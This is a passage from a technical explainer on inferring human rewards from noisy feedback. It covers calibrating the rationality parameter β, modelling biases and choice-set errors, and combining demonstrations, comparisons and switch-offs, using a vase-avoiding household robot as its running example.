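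Knowing β doesn't always determine a completely unknown reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that some changes to the reward leave a noisy-rational person's behaviour unchanged. One such change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. If the robot knocks over the vase on half of all shortcuts, a penalty of 6 per broken vase and a flat charge of 3 per shortcut lead to the same choices. But in a corridor where the vase always breaks, the first penalises a shortcut by 6 and the second by 3. The vase learner avoids this ambiguity because its designer specified that the penalty applies only to breakage.

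The straight line is exact only with unlimited answers. With 100 answers at each of d = 2 and d = 5, the standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) is 0.10 for a β of 0.25 and 1.1 for a penalty of 6. Changing the second length from 5 to 10 reduces these errors to 0.04 and 0.6 with the same number of answers. Few owners will answer 200 questions about a vase, so in practice the robot needs another source of information about β.

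### Calibration with a known reward

The most direct source is feedback about a reward that the robot already knows. Ghosal and colleagues use this procedure, separately for each type of feedback:

1. Choose a reward function at random and show it to the person, who has to give feedback as if it were their own.
2. Collect several pieces of feedback of one type.
3. Find the β that makes this feedback most likely. For a choice c from a choice set C, the quantity to maximise is β·r(c) − ln Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C, added up over all pieces of feedback.
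4. Use this value for the same type of feedback when the person's reward is unknown.

They used four calibration rewards and asked for five answers on each, so each type's β came from 20 pieces of feedback.

For comparisons and switch-offs, the third step picks the β for which the model predicts the average reward the person actually obtained, since the derivative with respect to β is zero there. Suppose a researcher tells the owner to treat the vase as worth 6, and she picks the two-step detour in 15 of 20 comparisons. Her average reward is (15·14 + 5·10)/20 = 13. The model predicts 10 + 4σ(4β), which equals 13 when β = ln(3)/4 ≈ 0.275. This reverses the derivation of the choice model, in which an average shortfall determined β.

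In a test on simulated people, Ghosal and colleagues report mean errors in the fitted β of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for switch-offs. They call the procedure highly accurate but don't state which true values of β they averaged over. An error of 0.06 is small if β is 1 but large if β is 0.1.

The β values were probably small, if the test used the same 20 answers. A question provides the most information about β when the two paths differ in reward by 2.4/β, so that the person gets it wrong about one time in 12. Even if all 20 questions are this informative, the standard error is about a third of β. An average error of 0.06 therefore fits a β of about 0.2, whereas a β of 1 would give an average error of about 0.27.

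Such errors may not matter much. If the owner's β is 0.25 and the robot assumes 0.33, the penalty comes out as 5 instead of 6 on two-step questions. This is consistent with the simulations, where fitted and true values led to about the same regret.

Easy questions cause a different problem. If a person answers all of them correctly, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so the estimate is infinite, which is the most harmful way to get β wrong. An owner with β = 1 has a 0.70 probability of answering all 20 two-step comparisons correctly. With five-step detours, the paths differ by only 1, and that probability falls to about 1 in 500. A designer can therefore make the questions harder until errors appear, or combine the answers with a prior that makes very large values of β unlikely.

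### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the procedure on the seven people mentioned earlier, for whom demonstrations were hard and comparisons easy. The participants were 21 to 58 years old, with a mean age of 28. Each saw five reward functions, one after another, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. A path could last at most 25 steps. Reaching the goal earned 250 points, which was enough that every optimal path ended there, though the shortest path was not always the best.

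For each reward, the researchers fitted β for each feedback type to the person's feedback on the other four. They then inferred the fifth reward from the feedback on it, once with the fitted values and once with the default of β = 1 for both types. This gives five trials per person and 35 in all. In a third condition, the robot also chose which type of feedback to use. Paired t-tests of fitted against default values gave these results:

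| Feedback used | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 | Fitted β better |
| Comparisons | 0.34 | No significant difference |
| Both, chosen by the robot | 0.0001 | Fitted β better, by a wide margin |

(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.) One would expect this pattern from the design. The demonstrations were noisy, so a default β of 1 was too high, while the comparisons were close to optimal, so the exact value of β hardly mattered.

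The sample is only seven people, and the p-values may be too low. Ghosal and colleagues computed their error bars over the 35 trials. If they did the same for the t-tests, they treated five results from one person as independent, although someone who is clumsy with the arrow keys is clumsy in all five. With seven people, a simple sign test gives p = 0.016 even if everyone's results go in the same direction. The active-learning result would probably remain significant under a stricter analysis, but the demonstrations result might not.

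The study also lacks a condition with one fitted β shared by both types of feedback. It compared separate fitted values with a default of 1 for both, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using separate values and how much from fitting β at all.

Another limit is that the fitting ignored the order of the blocks. For example, the robot learned the second reward with a β fitted partly to feedback the person gave later, on the third, fourth and fifth rewards. A real robot could fit β only to earlier feedback. If people steer better with practice, the β from their first attempts will be too low for their later ones.

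The biggest practical obstacle is that the method requires people to adopt an assigned reward function. Ghosal and colleagues concede that this may be difficult outside the laboratory, although they cite a driving simulator in which similar calibration worked well. Their own participants could see the colour values and a running score while they steered, whereas an owner deciding about her own vase has no score to guide her.

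Both the calibration and the test used assigned rewards, so the study didn't check whether a β fitted to assigned rewards also describes how people act on their own values. The fitted β could be too high, because the display saves people some of the thinking, or too low, because people care less about points than about their belongings. If it is too low, the robot would give too little weight to the owner's feedback about the vase.

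### Calibration on the task reward

A robot that already knows the task reward can sometimes estimate β, instead of having it assigned, by asking the owner to compare paths on which no vase breaks. Suppose it shows her a 4-step path and an 8-step path that both avoid the vase. The penalty cancels, so her answer contains no information about w, but the difference in reward is known to be 4. An owner with β = 0.25 picks the shorter path 73% of the time, and one with β = 1 picks it 98% of the time.

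The same method works for the other types of feedback. Demonstrations in an empty room show how far the owner strays from the shortest path when there is nothing to avoid. If a robot is four steps from a goal worth 8 and there is no vase, continuing is worth 4, so we expect an owner with β = 0.25 to switch it off by mistake 27% of the time.

That last figure shows a weakness of the method, which assumes that people are as careful about the penalty as they are about the task. Hardly anyone stops a harmless robot on a quarter of its runs, so estimating β from harmless runs would give a high value for switch-offs, although the same owner may be far less reliable when she has to reach for the button at the last moment. Similarly, it is easier to count steps than to weigh extra steps against a broken vase.

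One type of feedback can also be used to calibrate another. Suppose the owner picks the detour in 98.2% of comparisons at d = 2 but steers round the vase only 73.1% of the time. The log-odds are 4 and 1, so her β for comparisons is four times her β for steering, whatever w and the step cost are, provided that both types involve the same two paths. Once comparisons at several detour lengths have determined the penalty, steering at a single length is enough to estimate the β for steering.

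### Inferring β together with the reward

The alternative to a separate calibration phase is to treat β as another unknown and fit it to feedback about an unknown reward, averaging over the rewards the person might have. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. In Bayesian terms, the robot keeps a joint distribution over w and β and updates it with each answer. This doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the robot initially considers the three owners at the start of this section equally likely, answers at d = 2 will never change that belief.

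Suppose she answers 20 questions at each of two lengths, and picks the detour 15 times at d = 2 and 11 times at d = 5. The probability that she is a careful owner with w = 3 falls to about 1 in 75,000. The probability of w = 6 is 0.64 and that of w = 12 is 0.36, so the average penalty is 8.1. Forty answers are too few to tell whether she is careless or very careless, but the posterior reflects that uncertainty. A robot that used only the best β would act as though the penalty were certainly 6.

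Bobu and colleagues applied joint inference to a robot arm that moves a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. They gave the robot three features that a person might care about: efficient motion, staying close to the table, and keeping away from a laptop. It's impossible to sum over every path an arm could take, so they sampled 1,500 paths to represent the choice set. They restricted the weights and β to a grid of values and gave every point on the grid the same starting probability.

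Three demonstrations illustrate the method. A computer-generated perfect path that kept the cup close to the table led the robot to the right weights and the highest β on the grid. A real person's demonstration of the same goal also led to the right weights, but with a moderately high β and a more spread-out posterior. The third demonstration was another perfect path, which kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body wasn't one of the robot's features. The robot's posterior was almost uniform over the weights, and its estimate of β was the lowest on the grid.

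Bobu and colleagues consider this an advantage. When a person's feedback makes no sense under any reward the robot can represent, β falls, and the robot largely ignores the feedback instead of learning something false. If β is below a threshold for every candidate reward, the robot can stop and ask. But the estimated β then no longer measures only the person's care. An owner who always steers round a rug that the robot doesn't know about looks careless, and if the robot reuses her low β elsewhere, it will give her feedback too little weight.

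The method can also fail in the opposite way, by mistaking a missing feature for a little noise. Bobu and colleagues warn that this may happen when feedback based on a reward outside the robot's list still fits a listed reward fairly well. They expect this more often as the list grows, and think only much more feedback can solve it.

### Estimating β from a single push

A robot arm must respond to corrections while it moves, and joint inference over a fine grid is too slow for that. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how efficiently a person pushes the arm. They assume that the person first decides how the features of the path should change and then pushes to produce that change. All pushes that produce the same change lead to paths with equal reward, so the reward cancels and only the effort differs. A noisy-rational person is more likely to choose a gentler push.

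Let u be the push the robot feels, u* the smallest push with the same effect on the features, λ the cost of effort and k the number of dimensions of a push. After an approximation of the sum over pushes, the logarithm of the likelihood is

(k/2)·ln β − β·λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + a constant

and setting its derivative to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose the owner can push a robot sideways or upwards, so k = 2, and that λ = 1. Pushing it one unit sideways would clear the vase, and its height affects nothing the robot knows about. If she also pushes it one unit upwards, the wasted effort is (1 + 1) − 1 = 1 and β̂ = 1. If she pushes it two units upwards instead, the waste is 4 and β̂ = 0.25. If she pushes it exactly sideways, the waste is 0 and the estimate is infinite.

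This estimator doesn't need a known reward because the effort cost replaces the step cost. But the designer chooses λ, and doubling it halves β̂, so β̂ measures wasted force in arbitrary units and can't be compared with a β estimated from comparisons. β̂ is also estimated from a single observation.

Bobu and colleagues use β̂ as evidence of whether a push is about something the robot knows, rather than inserting it directly into the choice model. This requires pushes for which the answer is known. An earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), describes how the researchers collected them. Twelve people each corrected a robot arm once as it carried a cup along a fixed path. Each was asked to change one particular feature: the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its orientation. The researchers then computed β̂ as if the robot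 knew only some of the features, so that the same push could count as relevant or irrelevant.

They then fitted one distribution of β̂ to the relevant pushes and another to the irrelevant ones. During use, the robot compares each new β̂ with both distributions and scales its update by the probability that the push was relevant. In one example, a person pushed the robot to keep a mug upright, but the robot could represent only the distance to the table. A learner with a fixed β learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate, while the learner that estimated β changed its weights much less.

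To collect these examples, the researchers again had to assign people a goal. But they only had to name a feature, such as the distance to the table, and a feature is easier to explain than a full set of values and probably easier to follow.

### People who differ from each other

The people in a household who give feedback may not all be equally careful. Suppose one has β = 1 and another has β = 0.25, and both value the vase at 6. If the robot pools their answers at d = 2 and d = 5 and fits a single straight line, it estimates a β of 0.39 and a penalty of 6.5. The error in the penalty is modest, but more answers won't reduce it, because the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve.

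Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each person a separate rationality level β and have the robot choose whom to ask. In simulations with 21 people whose β ranged from 0 to 4, this worked better than always asking the most careful person, because mistakes give information about how much better one option is than another. The robot first asked careful people to find out which option was better, then asked less careful ones to find out by how much. The method requires knowing everyone's β in advance, and Barnett and colleagues leave estimating it to future work.

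Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do estimate it. They study language models, whose developers collect comparisons from very different people. One dataset they cite includes 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Separate values for each person would need many answers from each, so Liu and colleagues model rationality as a function of the person's circumstances x, such as age or education:

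β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x)

The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, and the method learns γ together with the reward. Because γ doesn't multiply ψ₀, ψ₀ fixes the scale. Suppose x is 1 if the owner is in a hurry and 0 otherwise, and the model is β(x) = 1 + γx. An unhurried owner then has a β of 1 whatever the value of γ. If ψ₀ were zero everywhere, doubling γ and halving all rewards would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scale would again be ambiguous.

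For a single owner, the log-odds βw − βd are linear in the two products, so standard logistic regression can estimate them. This no longer works when several people share one w but have different values of β, and the fit may get stuck at a poor solution. Liu and colleagues show that the problem is well behaved in the reward when γ is fixed, and in γ when the reward is fixed, so their algorithm alternates small steps in each. They prove that it converges to the true values if it starts close enough to them and the two sets of unknowns interact only weakly.

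The assumption that everyone shares the same reward is more questionable than the algorithm. Liu and colleagues allow β(x) to be negative to account for people who tend to prefer the worse answer. Suppose a child in the household chooses carefully (β = 1) but doesn't care about the vase at all. The child then takes the two-step detour 12% of the time. Fitting these choices with w = 6 for everyone gives β = −0.5, which mistakes a reasonable difference in values for hostility.

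Asking about detours of several lengths can reveal the mistake. At d = 5, the same model would need β = −5 to explain the child's choices, so no single value fits both lengths. A careless person's line is flatter, while the line of someone who cares less about the vase crosses zero at a shorter detour. The robot can tell the two apart by fitting a separate w and β to each person, but this takes more questions. The extra questions are worth asking when x includes traits such as age or nationality, since otherwise the robot could give less weight to a whole group's opinions because the group disagrees with the majority.

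How carefully people answer can also depend on the question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) treat β as a function of the query that may differ between labellers, which allows for people who are reliable only in their own field. Each such refinement adds parameters to estimate from the same answers. A household robot with a few dozen answers from two or three people can probably estimate one β per person or one per feedback type, but not one for every combination.

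### People who are still learning

A person's mistakes may also become rarer with time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models this case by keeping β fixed and assuming that the person's own estimate of the reward approaches the truth. The robot counts how often the person has chosen each option so far and finds the reward for which a noisy-rational person would choose with those frequencies. The paper proves that the average error of this strategy goes to zero over time, as long as something fixes the level of the rewards.

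Convergence can be slow. Suppose the owner has β = 1, and for her first 10 choices at d = 2 she thinks the vase is worthless. Then she learns that it was her grandmother's and values it at 6. After 100 choices, she has taken the detour about 90 times, and the counting strategy gives a penalty of 4.2. After 1,000 choices, it gives 5.6. A robot that ignored the first 10 choices would estimate the penalty much more accurately, but it would have to know when she changed her mind.

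The guarantees are weaker if the robot doesn't assume a noisy-rational model, but only that the person's average loss per choice goes to zero. It can then learn which option is best, but the paper proves that no method can recover the sizes of the rewards in general. The same problem arises if the vase's owner never errs, because her choices then give only a bound on the penalty.

The counting strategy also needs the value of β, so it doesn't help estimate β. If the robot fitted β and w jointly to all of the owner's choices, it would attribute part of her change of mind to carelessness, and its estimate of β would be too low for her later answers. A simple safeguard is to fit β separately to early and late feedback. If the two values differ by more than their standard errors, the robot should use the later one, or at least stop treating the owner's carelessness as constant.

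## When mistakes are systematic or the list of options is wrong

Even with a separate β for each type of feedback, the noisy-rational model treats the owner's mistakes as random. But a short-sighted or over-hopeful person errs in the same direction every time, and a person who never noticed the detour isn't making a mistake about the vase. Calibration still produces a β in these cases, but it may be of little use for predicting the person's next choice.

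### What one noise number cannot represent

In the noisy-rational model, an owner with any positive β takes most detours shorter than w and refuses most longer ones.

Suppose the owner is short-sighted and values every reward 10% less for each step it lies in the future. She has w = 6 and β = 1, and the shortcut breaks the vase on its second step. A detour delays the goal, which makes it worse for her than the extra steps alone. She takes a two-step detour 80% of the time and a five-step detour only 4% of the time. Without discounting, she would take them 98% and 73% of the time. With w = 6, the model predicts that she takes the five-step detour more than half the time for any positive β, so none can reproduce the 4%.

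If a researcher assigns her a penalty of 6 and calibrates β on these two questions, the best fit is 0.18. This low value makes the learner cautious, although it doesn't describe her short-sightedness. Suppose the robot starts with penalties of 0, 6 and 12 as equally likely, and she gives five typical answers: two detours and a shortcut at d = 2, and two shortcuts at d = 5. With β̂ = 1, the robot's average estimate of the penalty falls to 0.55, so it breaks the vase to save one step. With β̂ = 0.18, the estimate falls only to 2.85, so the robot takes the two-step detour.

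The advantage comes from staying close to the prior, and it disappears as answers accumulate. With unlimited answers at the two lengths, the learner with β̂ = 0.18 infers a penalty of 1.6 and the learner with β̂ = 1 infers 3.0.

### Three simulated biases

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β helps when the simulated person is biased. Each bias distorts the person's estimate of how good an action is, and the person then chooses noisily among actions based on the distorted estimates, with β = 1.

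- A short-sighted person discounts later rewards more heavily.
- A person who attends to extremes judges a path by its most intense moment. The value of a place becomes the average of max(r, (1 − α)·r + α·V(s′)), where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) the value of the next place. With α near 1, the person seeks the highest single reward on any path. With α near 0, only the immediate reward counts.
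- An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The believed probability of an outcome is proportional to its true probability times exp(τ × its value). A negative τ gives a pessimist.

With demonstrations, a fitted β gave lower regret than the default of 1 for short-sightedness and for attention to extremes, but not for optimism, where regret rose as τ moved away from 0. A learner that knew the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. In a simple driving simulator, fitting β also helped with short-sightedness and attention to extremes.

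The researchers also combined short-sightedness with attention to extremes. Regret was 0.37 ± 0.12 with the default β, 0.11 ± 0.08 with the fitted β and 0.05 ± 0.10 with the true model of the person. Given these margins of error, the gain from fitting is likely but not certain, and the difference between the fitted β and the true model is too small to be clear.

### Why a fitted β fails for an optimist

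Optimism matters only when outcomes are uncertain, so suppose again that the robot knocks the vase over on half of all shortcuts. The owner has β = 1 and τ = 0.2 and considers a detour of two steps. The more valuable the vase, the more likely she thinks it is to survive. She puts the chance of breaking it at 35% for w = 3, 23% for w = 6 and 8% for w = 12.

| True penalty | Unbiased owner takes the detour | Optimistic owner takes the detour | β that fits the optimist |
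|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 28% | 1.87 |
| 6 | 73% | 35% | −0.61 |
| 12 | 98% | 27% | −0.25 |

The last column corresponds to the first of two diagnostics that Ghosal and colleagues used. For every candidate reward, they computed the β whose noisy-rational behaviour is closest in KL divergence to the biased behaviour. If this β varies a lot across rewards, a value calibrated on one reward won't suit the others. They found little variation for short-sightedness and more for optimism.

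Their other diagnostic tests whether the behaviour reveals the reward at all. They fixed the true reward and measured how far the biased behaviour was from the noisy-rational behaviour under each of the other rewards. To learn from the behaviour, the learner needs a few rewards to fit much better than the rest. If the distances are all about the same, it can't single out the true reward. This happened with extreme optimism or pessimism (τ = ±40), where no reward fitted well, and with extreme short-sightedness (a discount factor of 0.1), where almost every reward fitted well.

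The table has the same problem. The optimist takes the detour 28% of the time if w = 3 and 27% if w = 12. Even a learner given her exact level of optimism would need several thousand choices in this corridor to tell the two values of w apart.

The spread of the distances is a better warning sign than variation in the fitted β. When the bias was attention to extremes, the fitted β hardly varied across rewards at any level, and it varied least at levels where fitting did worse than the true model. Both diagnostics require knowing how the person behaves under a given reward, so a designer can use them in simulation or in a pilot study with assigned rewards, but not on an owner whose preferences are unknown.

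### A bias can affect one type of feedback and spare another

Optimism is a mistaken forecast, so it affects demonstrations but not comparisons of finished paths. For example, the optimist with w = 6 might compare a recording of a shortcut on which the vase broke with one of a two-step detour. She can see that the vase broke, so she picks the detour 98% of the time. Her comparisons imply the correct penalty of 6, while a learner with β̂ = 1 infers 2.8 from her demonstrations. Switching the robot off also depends on a forecast, so an optimist would tend to do it too late.

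Short-sightedness, or caring less about what happens late in a recording, can also distort comparisons. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, even the true model recovered the reward only for a narrow range of discount factors. Within that range, fitting β helped substantially. For stopping times, the improvement was slight and not significant.

Using a separate β for each feedback type helps with biases as well as random noise, because the learner can give more weight to the less biased type. It doesn't remove the bias from the more biased type.

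### Miscounting the options

A learner can also go wrong if it has the right β but the wrong list of options. Suppose that there are three equally long shortcuts, all of which break the vase, and one detour. The owner has β = 0.25 and w = 6, and the detour adds two steps. If she weighs all four paths separately, she takes the detour with probability

e¹ / (e¹ + 3) = 0.475

A learner that assumes one shortcut and one detour solves σ(0.25·(ŵ − 2)) = 0.475 and gets ŵ = 1.6. The robot then breaks the vase rather than walk two extra steps, although the owner prefers the detour to each shortcut. A wrong β alone doesn't cause this error with two-step questions, because the inferred penalty stays on the correct side of 2.

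In general, if the owner weighs m shortcuts and n detours, and the learner counts one of each, the inferred penalty is off by ln(n/m)/β. Here the shift is −4.4. For an owner with β = 1 it would be −1.1, so the error is larger for careless people. The shift is the same at every detour length, so a learner that asks about several lengths finds the right β and fits the answers perfectly, but infers the wrong penalty.

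### How people treat similar options

The example assumes that the owner treats three near-identical shortcuts as three separate options. In the choice model, adding a copy of an option makes a person more likely to pick one of the copies, which economists have long criticised as the duplicates problem. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this online in *LESS is More*. One group saw a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long one to the right, and 47.5% chose left. (A third route, through the obstacle, was an attention check.) Another group of 37 saw the same routes plus two more on the right that closely resembled the original right-hand route.

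The noisy-rational model predicts that 23% of the second group should choose left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues propose a model, LESS, that divides the weight of each path by the number of similar paths, so that near-duplicates together count as one. LESS predicts 47.5%. The data differ significantly from the noisy-rational prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

These figures imply that people treated the three similar routes as about 1.3 routes. If the vase's owner did the same, a learner that counted one shortcut would infer a penalty of 5.0, and a learner that counted all three would infer 9.3. Merging near-duplicates is therefore the better default. But the estimate of 1.3 comes from only 37 people, and any value from about 0.7 to 2.7 is plausible.

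Similarity between options matters most when there are too many alternatives to list, as with a robot arm's possible paths, and the robot samples some of them. Under the noisy-rational model, the robot learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many of the sampled paths and too much from one that resembles few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug, then repeated the inference with 10 different samples of alternatives. With one demonstration and at most 100 sampled paths, LESS gave more consistent results on the task of avoiding a laptop. With larger samples the difference disappeared. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the noisy-rational model was more consistent. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

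### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The same can happen with the vase. Suppose the owner doesn't know about the detour and thinks her only options are a 4-step route and a 6-step route, both of which break the vase. Her choice of the shorter one gives no evidence about the penalty. But a robot that assumes she rejected a two-step detour, with β = 1 and the usual three candidates, lowers its average penalty from 6 to 0.12.

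Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava to find out which errors of this kind do the most harm. The simulated person always chose the best option in their own set, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different set. The researchers measured the regret of the robot's resulting behaviour relative to a robot that knew the person's true set, so a negative regret means the error happened to help.

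| Who has the best option in their set | The robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Person and robot | Larger | −0.04 |
| Person and robot | Partly different | 0.00 |
| Robot only | Larger | 0.23 |
| Robot only | Partly different | 2.06 |

Each row averages 24 tests. The median regret was 0 in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour. The average in the last row reflects a few tests with high regret, the worst at 24.7. In those tests, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. This happens in the vase example, because the shortcut is worse than the detour that the robot thinks she rejected.

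The first two rows mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove a result that explains why. If the person would pick the same option from either set, and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, the expected regret is zero. This is only weakly reassuring, because real people's blind spots aren't random. In a further test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end point. A path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal was better, and this one wrong assumption produced a regret of 0.67.

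Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume a large choice set, which makes the worst case less likely. But in the vase example, adding the 6-step route through the vase to the robot's assumed set raises the average penalty only from 0.12 to 0.13, because the robot still believes that the owner turned down the detour. It would do better to show her the detour. A comparison does this automatically, since both options are on the screen.

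### Whether choices can separate values from biases

If a model with random noise is wrong, a learner might try to infer the person's biases as well as their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The learner observes only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

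Suppose the owner chooses detours as though the vase were worth 6. She may value it at 6 and see the risk correctly, or value it at 12 and believe a shortcut is half as likely to break it as it really is. The log-odds of a detour are β(6 − d) either way, so questions about detours cannot distinguish the two cases.

Scientists usually respond to such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that this preference favours wrong answers. In one of the simplest pairs, the person values nothing and follows a fixed script. In another, the person is rewarded only for doing exactly what they do. Any pair also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person has the reverse of every value and always picks what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann prove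 these claims for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex, for example because it must describe many separate biases.

They also apply an earlier theorem to a robot that knows nothing about the reward. It shows that however the robot behaves, there is a reward under which it loses at least half as much as it could ever lose.

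The vase problem is easier because part of the reward is known. Each step reduces the reward by 1, which rules out the opposite pair, in which the owner likes walking and chooses what she likes least. Such an owner would take short detours and refuse long ones only if each step increased the reward. The theorem about losses doesn't apply either, because if w lies between 0 and 12, always taking a two-step detour loses at most 2, while always taking the shortcut can lose 10. However, the designer assumes the step reward and the noisy-rational model rather than inferring them from the owner's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's mistakes and so must already share some of these assumptions.

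### How much error a wrong model causes

In the worst case, a slightly wrong model of how a person chooses can badly mislead the learner. Hong and colleagues prove this for continuous actions, such as the force of a push. An arbitrarily small difference between the person and the assumed model can make the squared distance between the learned and true rewards more than half the largest possible between any two rewards. The researchers construct such a person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions the learner observed. They consider this kind of error unlikely in practice.

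Hong and colleagues' upper limit on the error, (2/c)·KL, holds only if the curvature constant c is positive. Informally, once an option has become less popular as the reward changes, it must never become more popular again. The optimist violates this condition, taking the shortcut 72% of the time when the penalty is 3, 65% when it is 6 and 73% when it is 12. Hong and colleagues know that exceptions exist, but in grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, including a test with human data, they found that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

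Skalse and Abate's theorem on ranking all behaviours allows for a wrong β but not for any bias. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the learner needs to find only the best behaviour, the model still works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their other choices. The optimist with w = 6 doesn't meet even this weaker condition, because she takes the detour only 35% of the time, although it loses her 2 steps and the shortcut loses her 3 on average.

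### Modelling the bias instead

One reply to these results is that a bias does little harm if the learner knows what it is. Chan and colleagues, who showed that noisy behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour, also simulated people with several biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed noisy rationality with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than any of the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to plan for. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

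This is good evidence for modelling known biases, but the simulated robot was given both the kind of bias and its strength. For a real owner, designers have to learn these from psychology experiments or calibration. Designers who don't know them can fit β, as Ghosal and colleagues do, as a compromise.

Another reply is the method of Horter and colleagues, which lowers β for individual answers that look biased to a language model. If D is the model's estimate of the probability of bias, the learner sets

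β = σ(k·(θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which β reaches one half and k says how steeply it falls. The estimate concerns the answer rather than the question, so someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps a high β.

In their main test, they trained a language model on a dataset of questions that provoke cognitive biases, relabelled so that the biased answer won three times out of four. The model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training with any fixed β they tried, and 67.6% after training with a varying β.

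A fixed β can't help here because it scales all answers equally, so it never overturns a majority. Suppose the owner picks the two-step detour once and, in haste, the shortcut three times. With β̂ = 1 the most likely penalty is 0.9, and with any other positive β̂ it is still below 2. If the learner uses β = 0.9 for the detour and 0.1 for each hasty shortcut, the estimate rises to 3.7, and the robot avoids breaking the vase.

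The method's gains depend on how well the bias detector works. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the detector identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time. The biased answers were simulated, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work on real people's answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. If the owner doesn't mind losing the vase, a detector that treats every shortcut as haste would lead the method to ignore her preference. Someone has to decide what counts as a bias, so the detector contains normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

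### Checks to run before trusting a penalty

A designer can find many of these problems by testing predictions on feedback that the learner hasn't seen. In the three-shortcut example, a learner that counts only one shortcut fits all the answers from that corridor perfectly, so testing it on a random tenth of them wouldn't expose the mistake. Holding back a whole corridor with a different number of shortcuts would. In a corridor with only one shortcut, the owner takes the two-step detour 73% of the time, but the learner predicts 47.5%, which is worse than guessing 50%. Testing on 40 answers from that corridor would expose the gap about nine times out of ten.

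The designer should run this test separately for each type of feedback, because a bias may affect only one. Predicting one type from a penalty learned from another also helps. The optimist's comparisons give a penalty of 6. With that penalty, the model predicts for any positive β that she will demonstrate the two-step detour more than half the time in the corridor where the vase breaks on half of all shortcuts. She does so only 35% of the time. The mismatch alone doesn't show which type is biased, but here the designer can guess that the demonstrations are, since only they depend on the optimist's forecast.

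If the designer has calibration data, they can also treat the assigned penalty as unknown and check whether the learner recovers it. Suppose that researchers assign four owners a penalty of 6 and ask each about detours of two and five steps until the answers leave no random error:

| Owner | β with the penalty fixed at 6 | β and penalty fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips, β = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 6 |
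| Short-sighted, β = 1 | 0.18 | 1.55 and 2.9 |
| Weighs three shortcuts, learner counts one, β = 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.25 and 1.6 |
| Optimistic, vase breaks half the time, β = 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 and 2.8 |

Only the first owner passes. The other three look like reasonably consistent people who care less about the vase than they actually do, and their answers would not reveal the error to anyone who didn't know the assigned penalty.

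Finally, the designer can repeat the inference for a range of assumed values of β, such as 0.1 to 5, separately for each type, and see whether the robot's decisions change. For the owner with random slips, they change a great deal if she has answered only two-step questions. If half the questions were about eight-step detours, they change only for detours of six or seven steps. The sweep therefore shows whether the designer needs a better estimate of β. It doesn't detect biases, because a penalty estimate can stay the same across values of β and still be wrong. To detect biases, the designer needs the held-back corridors and the assigned penalties.

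## Combining several types of feedback into one penalty

The vase's owner may steer the robot on one day, compare recordings on another and press the off button on a third. All of this feedback concerns the same penalty, so the robot can learn from it together. Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods and give each type its own β:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | w) = Πᵢ [ exp(βᵢ·r_w(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ·r_w(ψᵢ(c))) ]

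The product runs over the n pieces of feedback, and each sum runs over the options c in that piece's choice set. Pieces of the same type share a β. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as before. Types that don't follow the noisy-rational formula, such as ratings or stops under the hazard model, can each contribute their own factor.

The formula has no separate term for how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. The coefficients determine that.

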